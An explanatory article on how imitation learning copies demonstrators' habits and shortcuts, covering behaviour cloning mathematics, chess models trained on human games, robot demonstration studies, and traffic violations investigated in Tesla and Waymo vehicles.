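# How imitation learning absorbs the shortcuts and norm violations of human demonstrators

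## Learning by copying, and three ways a fault gets in

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying records of someone, or something, already doing it. It is appealing because, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) observe in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a teacher can often show a behaviour more easily than an engineer can build it by hand. When driving, for example, it would take a very long rulebook to state how much to slow down for a cyclist wobbling past a parked van, but an ordinary driver judges this without thinking, and a camera and a few sensors can record what the driver did.

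Suppose a company wants a car that drives itself through a city. It fits a fleet with cameras and records, several times a second, the view through the windscreen and the positions of the steering wheel and pedals. The drivers are the demonstrators. Technical papers call them "experts", even when they drive badly. A demonstrator can also be a program, or a mixture of many people. Training on the recordings produces a policy, the rule that turns what the car observes into an action.

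Imitation learning aims to reproduce the demonstrator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, treat expecting more as a common confusion, because the methods that try to improve on the demonstrator need extra machinery. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system learns by trial, and a numerical reward measures how well it did. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, explain that imitation learning can do without a reward because it assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal, or at least good. This is a real advantage, because rewards are hard to design and a system can exploit a badly designed one in ways nobody wanted. But what counts as good driving then depends entirely on whose driving the company recorded.

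### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats the recordings as an ordinary prediction problem: given this view of the road, what did the driver do? Write *o* for an observation, *a* for the action the driver took, and D for the whole collection of recorded pairs. The policy has adjustable parameters θ (in a neural network, its weights), and π_θ(a | o) is the probability it gives to action *a* on seeing *o*. Training looks for the parameters that achieve

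$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\big]$$

This objective makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, on average, given what the car observed at the time. Because of the logarithm, the penalty rises steeply as the policy gives a lower probability to what the driver did, from about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 to about 4.6 at 0.01. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) states the objective in this form. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in the robotics survey *Physical AI*, write it with a minus sign, as a loss to minimise, and give the policy recent history and the task as well as the current view.

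No term in the formula depends on whether an action was safe, lawful or sensible. For example, the recordings might show a junction with a stop sign 100 times, in views the policy cannot tell apart. The driver rolls through in 70 of them and stops in 30. If *p* is the probability the policy gives to rolling through, training maximises 70 log *p* + 30 log(1 − *p*), which peaks at *p* = 0.7. A policy that always stopped would get the worst possible score, minus infinity, because it would give probability zero to 70 recorded actions. If engineers want a policy that always takes the single most probable action, one of the targets that *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) analyses, the car will roll through every time.

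Steering is a continuous quantity, and many systems output it as a single number, trained to minimise the squared difference from the driver's. If half the drivers pass a parked van on the left and half on the right, the system learns the average and steers into the van. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem with a robot hand that could take a cup by the handle or by the rim. This fault comes from the form of the policy, and designers can avoid it, for example with policies that can represent several distinct actions at once. In one insertion task with a tolerance of one millimetre, such a policy succeeded 83.3% of the time, against 6.7% for one trained with squared error.

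Osa and colleagues divide imitation learning into behaviour cloning, which copies behaviour directly, and inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the objective behind it. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but has little information about what to do at one the demonstrator never visited. With inverse reinforcement learning, the robot would instead infer that the demonstrator prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, then plan new routes accordingly.

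### From balancing a broom to driving a van

The method is older than its name, for which Osa and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Bain and Sammut. Widrow and F. W. Smith wrote "Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems" in 1964, according to Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow*. Widrow's test problem was to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. According to course slides from Harvey Mudd College, his first balancer used Adaline, a simple trainable unit, which learned by observing a controller already at work. The unit took the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole as inputs, and learned to output the right force. The controller that served as the demonstrator was not necessarily a person. A later version by Tolat and Widrow used pairs of 5-by-11-pixel images as input and needed 110 weights and a threshold.

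For cars, the usual starting point is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version on 1,200 artificial road images, for which a program rather than a human driver supplied the correct steering, because collecting enough real images under enough conditions looked impractical. In the follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau had a person drive the van at about 4 miles per hour while the network trained on the live camera image and the driver's current steering. After roughly five minutes, the network could drive that road, including stretches it had never encountered. Other networks trained the same way handled a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway, at up to 20 miles per hour.

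The 1989 experiments also show the two ways of testing a policy. Pomerleau first ran an open-loop test, in which the policy's choices don't affect the next image. He gave the network new artificial images and compared its steering with the correct answer; it came within two of its 45 steering units about 90% of the time. He then ran closed-loop tests, in which each choice changes the next image. The network kept to a simulated road for several miles, then steered the real van along 400 metres of woodland path at half a metre per second.

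A good open-loop score does not guarantee good driving. Gao and colleagues make the same point about behaviour cloning in general, citing the robomimic study, which compared six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks and found that a low error on held-out recordings did not ensure success at the task. Much of this is due to distribution shift, the difference between the situations in the recordings and those the policy meets when it acts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that this difference arises because the demonstrator's choices produced the situations in the training data, while the policy's own choices produce the ones it faces in use.

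Imitation learning is still used despite these problems. Gao and colleagues describe robot policies that start from large pretrained models and learn from demonstrations. These include vision-language-action models, which take in images and an instruction and output robot actions. Such work draws on large datasets. Open X-Embodiment pools datasets from 21 institutions, and RoboMIND holds 107,000 trajectories across 479 tasks, recorded by people operating robots remotely. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point to another use, in which a compact network learns to imitate a slow, specialised algorithm and can then replace it. Language models also learn by imitation, from human text.

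### A fault copied faithfully

Suppose the company's car does something wrong at a junction. The fault could have got in in one of three ways, and we can tell them apart fairly well by asking whether it would go away if the company had unlimited further recordings of the same sort of drivers on the same sort of roads, logged by the same sensors.

If the car rolled through the stop sign because the drivers do, more recordings won't help, since the training procedure has worked correctly. More recordings bring the policy's estimate of how often drivers roll through closer to the true figure, but that figure is itself the problem. In the example above, a million approaches would put *p* at 0.7 far more precisely than a hundred did. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis accept that imperfect demonstrators can lead a system to replicate poor behaviour, particularly in unusual cases. Gammelli and colleagues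 list dependence on the quality of the demonstrations among the limits of behaviour cloning that remain after the standard corrections for distribution shift.

Slips are a partial exception. If a driver twitches the wheel sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right, the errors roughly cancel in a policy fitted to the average, and they cancel better with more recordings. Pomerleau's system kept 200 road scenes in memory and made room for new ones by discarding scenes that the network already handled well. The driver's momentary steering mistakes, which the network could not fit, would have stayed and gradually filled the memory, so he had the system discard some scenes at random too. A habit that most drivers share does not cancel. Slips also persist if the policy picks actions at random in proportion to how often they were recorded, since it will then slip about as often as the drivers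 did.

### The right act for the wrong reason

A policy can also match the drivers' actions while relying on something that didn't influence their decisions. Gammelli and colleagues warn that demonstrations often contain much information irrelevant to the task. The formula doesn't identify which information is irrelevant. If the camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the light predicts braking very well. The light is a shortcut, meaning a cue that accompanies the action in the records but isn't the reason for it.

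Unlimited data may or may not help here. If a cue and the real reason for an action coincide in every recording, a policy that uses the cue and a policy that uses the reason give the same probability to every recorded action. They therefore get the same score, even after a billion more such recordings. Only recordings that contain one without the other can separate the two policies. If one recording in a thousand is like that, a larger collection will contain more of them, but they will still make up only a small share of the average, so getting them wrong barely lowers the score of a policy that relies on the cue. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* similarly warns that a highly predictive cloned policy can be brittle, because the correlations it uses need not hold under other conditions.

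ALVINN's training included an early guard against this. Besides the camera image, the 1989 network received an input indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and it had to output the same information for the current image. This rarely changes between images, so the network could have scored well by copying the input to the output without using the image. Pomerleau set the input to random values early in training, which made copying useless until the network had learned to determine this from the image.

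That changed the kind of data while keeping the amount the same. Gao and colleagues report that a study of robot data collection by Lin and colleagues similarly suggests prioritizing new environments and objects once further repetitions under the same conditions bring diminishing returns. For the car, a month of recordings from vehicles with a different dashboard could be more useful than another year from the original fleet.

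### Small errors that lead where nobody drove

Small errors can also compound, even when the demonstrators have no bad habits and the data contains no misleading cues. For example, the car may steer slightly wrong and end up half a metre closer to the kerb than any driver in the recordings. The view is now a little unfamiliar, so its next action is a little worse, and it moves further from the situations it has learned to handle. Pomerleau anticipated this problem in 1989, when training on a human driver was still only a plan, and wrote that the network would need examples of recovering from mistakes as well as of accurate driving. A competent driver provides hardly any examples of recovery, because they rarely stray from the middle of the road.

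He used software to create the missing views. It shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of a quarter of a metre, and corrected the driver's steering for each shift. Each moment of good driving became fifteen training examples, fourteen of them from positions the driver had not steered the van into.

More recordings of the same kind reduce this problem, mainly because the policy makes smaller errors in familiar situations and so leaves them less often. A policy that matched the drivers exactly in every situation they met would never leave those situations. No real collection of recordings produces such a policy, and over a long drive small errors can do disproportionate damage. Theorists are still working out how bad this gets. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) calls compounding error the classic limitation of behaviour cloning, but also cites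 recent work that identifies settings in which the guarantees do not weaken as the task gets longer. All of this assumes that conditions stay as they were during recording. If the fleet recorded only dry roads, more recordings of dry roads will not teach the car how its brakes behave on ice.

More data can even do harm if it lacks variety. Pomerleau found that training the network on images from a long straight stretch of road, in the order they arrived, risked making it forget what it had learned about curves and always steer straight ahead.

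### Telling the routes apart

An open-loop test can miss all of these faults. If the company scores the policy on held-out recordings from the same fleet, the policy gets full credit for rolling through stop signs as often as the drivers do. The recordings contain the same dashboard light, so the shortcut still works. The policy never moves the car during the test, so it cannot drift. A closed-loop test will usually expose drift, and it will expose a shortcut if the cue and the real reason for an action don't occur together at some point in the drive. It can still miss a copied fault unless somebody checks the drive against the traffic code, because a car that rolls through a stop sign can reach its destination without incident.

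A single failure also doesn't show how the fault got in. Gao and colleagues make this point about a robot gripper that closes without securing a cup. The cause could be an outdated estimate of the cup's position, an unsuitable grasp or a late movement. For the car at the stop sign, the company would have to check several possible causes. It could count how often its drivers rolled through that junction. It could mask the dashboard light, or any other cue it suspects, and see whether the policy's choice changes. It could also check whether the car approached the line at a speed or an angle that appears nowhere in the recordings.

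## What training does with a demonstrator's bad habits

Suppose the company finds that drivers roll over the line at 8 km/h in 995 of 1,000 recorded approaches to a stop sign and stop fully in the other 5. Tesla has reported a similarly low rate of full stops among human drivers. The car's behavior at the sign depends on how its engineers turn these recordings into an action.

Some policies output a single speed *s* for crossing the line. If training minimises the squared difference from the drivers' speeds, it looks for the *s* that minimises

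$$5\,(s-0)^2 + 995\,(s-8)^2$$

The speed that minimizes the average squared error is the mean, (995 × 8)/1,000 = 7.96 km/h. The five drivers who obeyed the law slow the car by 0.04 km/h, too little for passengers or pedestrians to notice. The average squared error at that speed is about 0.32, while a policy that always stopped would have an error of 63.68, 200 times as large.

Other policies output a probability for each action. Training then gives rolling a probability of 0.995 and stopping 0.005, calculated as in the 70-to-30 example. The engineers must also decide how the car picks an action. It never stops if it always takes the most probable action, but if it samples from the probabilities, it stops as often as the drivers did, on average once in 200 approaches.

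All of this assumes that the policy can't distinguish the five approaches where drivers stopped from the rest. If those drivers stopped because a lorry was crossing, the policy can learn to stop for lorries. It will then roll through even more reliably when the road is clear, since no recording shows a driver stopping in that situation.

The company could make each full stop count more in training. For the 5 stops to count as much as the 995 rolls, each needs a weight of 995/5 = 199. Even that doesn't make the car stop reliably:

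| How the policy acts | No weighting | Full stops weighted 199 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the average speed | Crosses at 7.96 km/h | Crosses at 4 km/h |
| Takes the commonest action | Always rolls | Tie between rolling and stopping |
| Samples | Stops once in 200 approaches | Stops once in 2 approaches |

No driver crossed the stop line at 4 km/h. For a sampling policy to stop 99 times in 100, each of the five recordings of a full stop would need a weight of 19,701. Those five recordings would then dominate what the policy learns about the junction, including anything else the drivers happened to be doing. A person also has to decide that the full stops are worth copying, because the training loss doesn't measure that.

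### How a policy can beat its demonstrators

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a performance ceiling for systems that get no reward or other correcting signal, where a policy can be no better than the people it copies. Under some assumptions, this ceiling holds for a policy that samples its actions, but a policy that favours the most common action can exceed it.

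Both halves of that claim come from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*. Their setting has *k* demonstrators who all face the same situations and are equally likely to have supplied any given record. A perfectly trained policy then reproduces the average of their behaviour:

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid o) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(a \mid o)$$

Here π_i is the behaviour of demonstrator *i*. If the policy samples from this average, its expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' rewards, which can't be higher than the best demonstrator's reward.

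Engineers can change how the policy samples, though, with a setting called temperature, written τ. In its usual form it turns each probability *p*(*a*) into

$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At temperature τ = 1, the action probabilities don't change. As τ falls towards zero, the most common action gets nearly all the probability, which amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy beats all its demonstrators at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always taking the most common action would beat them.

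If a single demonstrator usually takes the right action and occasionally picks one at random, the random picks are spread over all the options. The right action is therefore still the most common, and sampling from the trained model at a low temperature removes the random mistakes. The same happens when several demonstrators are each good at a different part of the task and act randomly on the rest.

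To test this, the researchers trained chess-playing networks on games from the website Lichess, using only players below a maximum rating of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500 (stronger players have higher ratings). The networks learned to predict the next move from written transcripts, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each network then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

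At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at around 1,500. The one trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not beat its demonstrators. The researchers suspect that its data was too uniform. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player is something like a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1,500-rated player and a 2,000-rated one. Players' choices did become less varied as the rating limit rose. But the researchers compared only three networks, and they could measure variety only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

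Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1,000-limit network's average chance of winning only from 37.8% to about 40%, but in some positions the gain was over 5 percentage points. This fits the familiar picture of a weak player who does reasonably well until one terrible move. Zhang and colleagues say they have shown that the method removes errors, but have no evidence that it finds ideas a human expert could not.

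### Errors that most people share

The same setting has the opposite effect at the stop sign. A temperature of 0.5 reduces the chance of a full stop from one in 200 to about one in 39,600, because a low temperature makes rare actions rarer, even when the rare action is the legal one. A habit that most demonstrators share can therefore become more common in the policy than it was among the demonstrators.

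A lot depends on whether demonstrators share the same errors or make different ones. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the second case in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, then simulated 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts and had a randomly chosen false belief about each of the others. A small language model trained on paragraphs written by these experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

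Suppose 20 out of 100 people give the right answer to a question, and the other 80 are spread evenly over 40 wrong answers. The right answer wins with 20 votes, against 2 for each wrong one. But if 30 of those 80 people share one misconception, the misconception wins by 30 votes to 20. A policy that always gives the most common answer is then wrong every time, while a person picked at random from the group would be right one time in five.

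Abreu and colleagues accept that real non-experts often have the same misconceptions, but they describe another way a model can do better than its sources. If people write mostly about what they know, the records on a question can be mostly right even when most people would get it wrong. Lawyers, for example, comment on law more than other people do. For this to work with two experts, the one who is better on a question must also tend to be the one who supplied the record. This helps little when a model learns from drivers at stop signs, because careless drivers come to stop signs as well as careful ones.

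Chess gives some idea of how much human error is shared. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) present Maia, a model built to reproduce human moves, including mistakes. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in a single rating band, with bands ranging from 1,100 to 1,900. Unlike ordinary chess programs, Maia doesn't search through future moves, because searching made its predictions of human play worse.

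The versions of Maia matched the human move between 46% and 52% of the time, and each was most accurate on players near its own rating band. Stockfish, limited to looking a fixed number of moves ahead, matched it 33% to 41% of the time. Even at its weakest, Stockfish matched strong players better than weak ones, so a weakened chess program does not make the mistakes that weak players make.

CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia, was surprised that a model could learn the style of 1,100-rated players. Weak players might have mixed good moves with random blunders, which would have left no such style to learn. But even when a player made a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen where the opponent could take it, Maia predicted that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. Maia outputs the move it rates most probable, so in those positions the blunder was its best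 estimate of what players at that level usually do, and a lower temperature would only make the blunder more certain.

Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each version of Maia plays better than the rating band it was trained on. They compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1,100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out, but Maia 1100 still makes plenty of human-like blunders. A policy can therefore be stronger than its typical demonstrator and still have the faults its demonstrators share.

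Newer models copy people more closely. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that Maia-3 matches 57.1% of human moves on a test set, compared with 51.6% for whichever version of the original Maia was closest to the player's rating. Most Lichess games are between players of middling strength, so the researchers resampled the games to represent demonstrators of all skill levels equally.

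A network that copies a human blunder may still have the information to avoid it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a single network that takes the player's rating as an input. They collected over a million positions in which the network blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, with little variation across rating settings. Retraining only the final layer, which turns that activity into a move, raised the share of best moves at settings below 1,200 from 14.4% to 82.8%.

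That is a large recovery, but Maia-2 could already find the best move in these positions at a higher setting, and it had learned from both strong and weak players. The result gives no reason to expect good behaviour from a network whose demonstrators never behaved well.

### Robots with uneven teachers

In robotics, the standard early evidence on mixed demonstrators is the robomimic study, by Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Six people controlled simulated robot arms over the internet with smartphones. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each gave 50 demonstrations of most tasks. The researchers then trained policies on each pair separately. On a task that involves picking up a square nut and placing it on a rod, the results were:

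| Operators | Average steps per demonstration | Success, plain behaviour cloning | Success, cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 357 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Adequate | 265 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Experienced | 185 | 58.7% | 66.0% |

"Memory" here means a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. On an easier task, moving a drinks can into a bin, plain cloning's success rate ranged from 56.7% with the inexperienced pair to 83.3% with the experienced pair. Adding memory raised these rates to 92.0% and 99.3%, which narrowed the gap. These figures somewhat overstate performance, since they use the best success rate each policy reached at any point in training.

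I hesitate to conclude from the nut results that the policy copied the demonstrators' failures, because the main recorded difference between the groups was that less skilled people took longer to solve the task. A slow, wandering demonstration is harder to fit and gives the policy more steps in which to go wrong.

The effect of mixing the groups depended on the policy. Adding the inexperienced pair's 100 nut demonstrations to the experienced pair's 100 lowered the success rate of plain cloning from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised that of cloning with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. With 200 demonstrations from one proficient operator, cloning with memory reached 84.0%.

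Another test included deliberate failures. For each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a demonstration that put the can in the bin and another that tossed it out of the robot's reach. When trained on both kinds, plain cloning succeeded 64% of the time and cloning with memory 70%, though cloning with memory is nearly perfect when trained on 100 good demonstrations alone. The best method that also received a reward for success reached only 75.3%, even though the reward should have allowed it to tell the two kinds apart.

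*Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) asked five people with no technical background, aged 31 to 61, to teach simulated kitchen and assembly tasks. Nobody told them to make mistakes, but many of their demonstrations were so faulty that policies trained on them often never succeeded. The researchers mixed these demonstrations with expert ones and trained a modern policy with and without the ones known to be bad. Removing the bad demonstrations raised success from 34% to 45% on the nut task, from 73% to 81% on making coffee and from 73% to 79% on putting away a mug. It made no clear difference on the longest task, which had seven steps (79% with them, 77% without), perhaps because even a faulty demonstration of a long task contains several steps done well.

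For safety, two of the researchers acted out common user errors on a real robot arm. Adding 20 of these demonstrations to 40 good ones cut the success rate at the first step, picking up a piece of broccoli, from 45% to 20%. The success rate on the whole task was 15% (3 of 20 trials) with or without them, which is too few successes to conclude much about their effect.

Sojib and colleagues also built a filter that finds faulty segments without labels by looking for those that differ from the rest. It assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones, and they acknowledge that the system is likely to learn undesirable behaviour when they don't. At the stop sign, bad demonstrations outnumber good ones, so a filter like this would probably discard the five full stops.

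### Habits that come from the controls

Equipment can force bad habits on even skilled demonstrators. In *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) collected demonstrations with a joystick that moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time. To reach an object up and to the left, the operator has to move the arm up, switch modes, and then move it left, or do the same in reverse order, although the arm could move in both directions at once. A policy trained by behaviour cloning reproduced the slow, segmented motion and took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object. A policy trained to make progress towards the goal, without copying the operator's actions, took 12 seconds.

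A small simulated grid shows the same thing more clearly. The demonstrator could move only up, down, left and right, and went from the top-left corner to the bottom-right along two edges. The learner could also move diagonally. All the existing methods that Li and colleagues tried, including some that learn a reward from the demonstrations, kept to the edges. Only their own method cut across the middle.

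Recruiting more operators would not help with habits like these, because everyone who uses the same joystick makes the same detour. Rolling through a stop sign is also a shared habit rather than a random slip. But the remedy Li and colleagues use for the joystick would work poorly for driving. They reward progress towards a goal, which favours shorter and faster routes, so it would also favour rolling through a stop sign, which is faster than stopping.

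## Traffic violations in cars trained on human driving

A car that breaks a traffic law may have copied human drivers, but engineers may also have programmed the violation, or the car may have misread a sign or signal. These causes can look the same to an observer, but they need different fixes. Tesla, for example, seems to have produced rolling stops in two different ways within a few years.

### Rolling stops by design and by imitation

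Tesla's engineers programmed the first rolling stops into Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driver-assistance system, as a feature. From late 2020, test versions could cross an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h) if they detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022, after discussions with the US regulator, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars and switched the feature off with a software update.

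In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, live-streamed a drive with version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), in which a neural network replaced most of the hand-written driving code. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that Musk said no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign. The system learned from videos recorded by Teslas and mimicked human drivers. At one intersection the car slowed, rolled over the painted line and carried on. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

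Of the Tesla cases, this one is the most likely to be a copied violation. The company's account fits the stop-sign calculation, but one video of a rolling stop doesn't prove that the car copied human drivers, since it could have misjudged where the line was.

The 0.5% figure is a company statement, not an independent measurement. According to Notebookcheck, Musk first said during the same drive that barely 5% of drivers slow to zero speed. This tenfold difference matters for training because each full stop would need a weight of 19 to balance the rolling stops if the rate is 5%, but 199 if it is 0.5%. The rate also depends on how one counts full stops. A wheel sensor that registers 1 km/h shows a rolling stop where a police officer might see a full one, and a driver waiting behind another car may stop for that car rather than for the sign.

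Tesla has since published stop-sign results in *Article 39*, a safety dossier supporting its application for European approval. The dossier covers tests on fixed routes in six European cities between June and November 2025. A test counted as a failure if the trained safety driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or prevent a violation. Drivers intervened in 191 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 7%, about 20 times the rate at pedestrian crossings. The totals don't separate cars that rolled through a stop sign from cars that missed it, so they don't show how many failures reflect a habit learned from human drivers. Such a habit is plausible because what drivers do at stop signs differs widely from what the law requires. However, the failure rate for keeping out of bus lanes was also 7%, and there a misread marking seems at least as likely an explanation.

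The same problem arises with fatal crashes. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 in New Jersey ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man, and that Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged. That doesn't establish whether the system detected the sign.

### Red lights and the question of what the car saw

On 7 October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation (PE25012) into traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. It covers an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's case summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. Most reports describe cars that ran a red light at an intersection or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic.

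Several details suggest that the cars were not copying human drivers. Some cars came to a complete stop at the red light and then drove into the intersection, which few human drivers do. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that its layout or signals played a part, since a habit copied from drivers across the country should show up at many intersections. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. Some complaints also allege that the car failed to detect or display the signal correctly.

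The 2023 demonstration included an error of this kind. Musk had to take over when the car tried to drive through a red light. Electrek reports that the car had detected a green light meant for another lane. More recordings of law-abiding drivers would help only if the network learned from them which signal belongs to which lane.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla in December 2025, requires evidence that could settle such cases. For each crash, Tesla must provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It must state how the system classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether the classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with map data, and what movement the system planned. If the car classified a red light as green, it misperceived the signal, but if it classified the light correctly and still planned to cross, the fault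 lies in what it had learned or what engineers had programmed it to do. This evidence may still be inconclusive for a single network that turns camera images directly into driving, because the signal it reports may not be the information that determined its action.

By then the regulator had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. It later extended the deadline for parts of Tesla's answer to 23 February 2026. In its request for more time, which NHTSA (2026) reproduces, Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand. Electrek listed the investigation as still running in March 2026, so NHTSA had not established a cause for the red-light cases at that point. That month NHTSA upgraded a different investigation, into how FSD performs in reduced visibility, to an engineering analysis, which is a more advanced stage.

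### Speeding with the wrong limit on the screen

A Belgian road test suggests that when a car trained on human driving speeds, it is not necessarily copying human drivers, even though many of them speed. Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 km over three days in July 2026 and published its findings in September. *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, where it averaged 44 km/h.

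The screen showed that the car had recognised the 30 km/h signs, but it often displayed a limit of 50. If the system was using 50 as the limit, a speed of 44 would be within it. The fault would then lie in how the system combines signs, maps and other information into a single limit, and training on slower human drivers would not correct that.

But people also drive above 30 in such zones, so a copied habit could produce a similar average. It would help to compare streets where the screen correctly showed 30 with streets where it showed 50. If the car still drove at 44 with a 30 on the screen, copying or a deliberate allowance for speeding would become much more likely.

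In its European dossier, Tesla asks for permission to let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic. A function called "vision max speed" raises the car's maximum speed above that limit. Tesla argues, in part, that the detected limit is sometimes wrong and the function corrects for this. When an FSD car speeds, a wrongly detected limit, this function and the speeds learned from human drivers could all contribute.

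Zuduo Zheng, a transport researcher at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues used a Tesla with FSD daily for more than 100 days. *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) reports that they had to intervene more than 90% of the time at time-restricted speed limits, such as those in school zones. In one case the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, long after the school day. This looks like trouble working out when the limit applies, because a driver's habit of ignoring the limit would not explain it. Tesla recorded only 3 failures in 652 school-zone tests in Europe, perhaps because the signs, the software or the criteria for intervening were different.

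A US petition alleges that Tesla's driverless taxis speed through active school zones. NHTSA opened a file on the petition in October 2026, listing four incidents and no crashes (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. Four incidents are too few to favour any of the explanations.

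### Waymo's assertive driving

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a reputation for extremely cautious cars, but by late 2025 people in San Francisco were describing less cautious driving. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports an illegal U-turn in front of two police officers, a lane change without a signal, and a car that began to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian had passed in front of it. A few months earlier, SFist (2025) had described Waymo cars creeping forward at crosswalks before a pedestrian was fully clear, as many drivers do.

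Waymo attributes the behaviour to a deliberate change rather than to habits the cars picked up from the city's drivers. Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager there, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that it could not have expanded in San Francisco otherwise. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) also reports that the company attributes the behaviour to a change in programming.

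So the general shift was deliberate, though "programming" could mean new rules, different training data or a different reward. Ludwick confirmed that one kind of violation was intended, crossing a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, but he would not discuss individual violations. The deliberate shift doesn't explain every incident, and the car that made the U-turn may have missed the sign.

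The evidence for rolling stops is weaker. One resident told Bindley that a friend had described a Waymo slowing at an intersection without quite stopping. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. If the friend was right, the car didn't behave as designed, but we can't determine from one second-hand account whether imitation contributed.

### Whom drivers yield to

Some violations depend on who is in the road. To study this in human drivers, Beliveau, Haddad and colleagues at the University of Texas recorded two Austin intersections with traffic lights between April and June 2024 and coded the footage by hand. *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors* describes 17,251 crossings and 2,767 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle. The researchers counted coming too close to someone already crossing as a failure to yield.

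Drivers failed to yield in 12.1% of encounters with white pedestrians, 15.7% with brown pedestrians and 16.2% with Black pedestrians. The rate was 13.6% for men and 11.5% for women. It was 39.7% for people who showed signs of homelessness, such as worn clothes or a shopping cart, and 12.3% for everyone else. But only 275 people in the sample showed such signs. If they met vehicles about as often as other pedestrians did, the 39.7% is based on fewer than 50 encounters.

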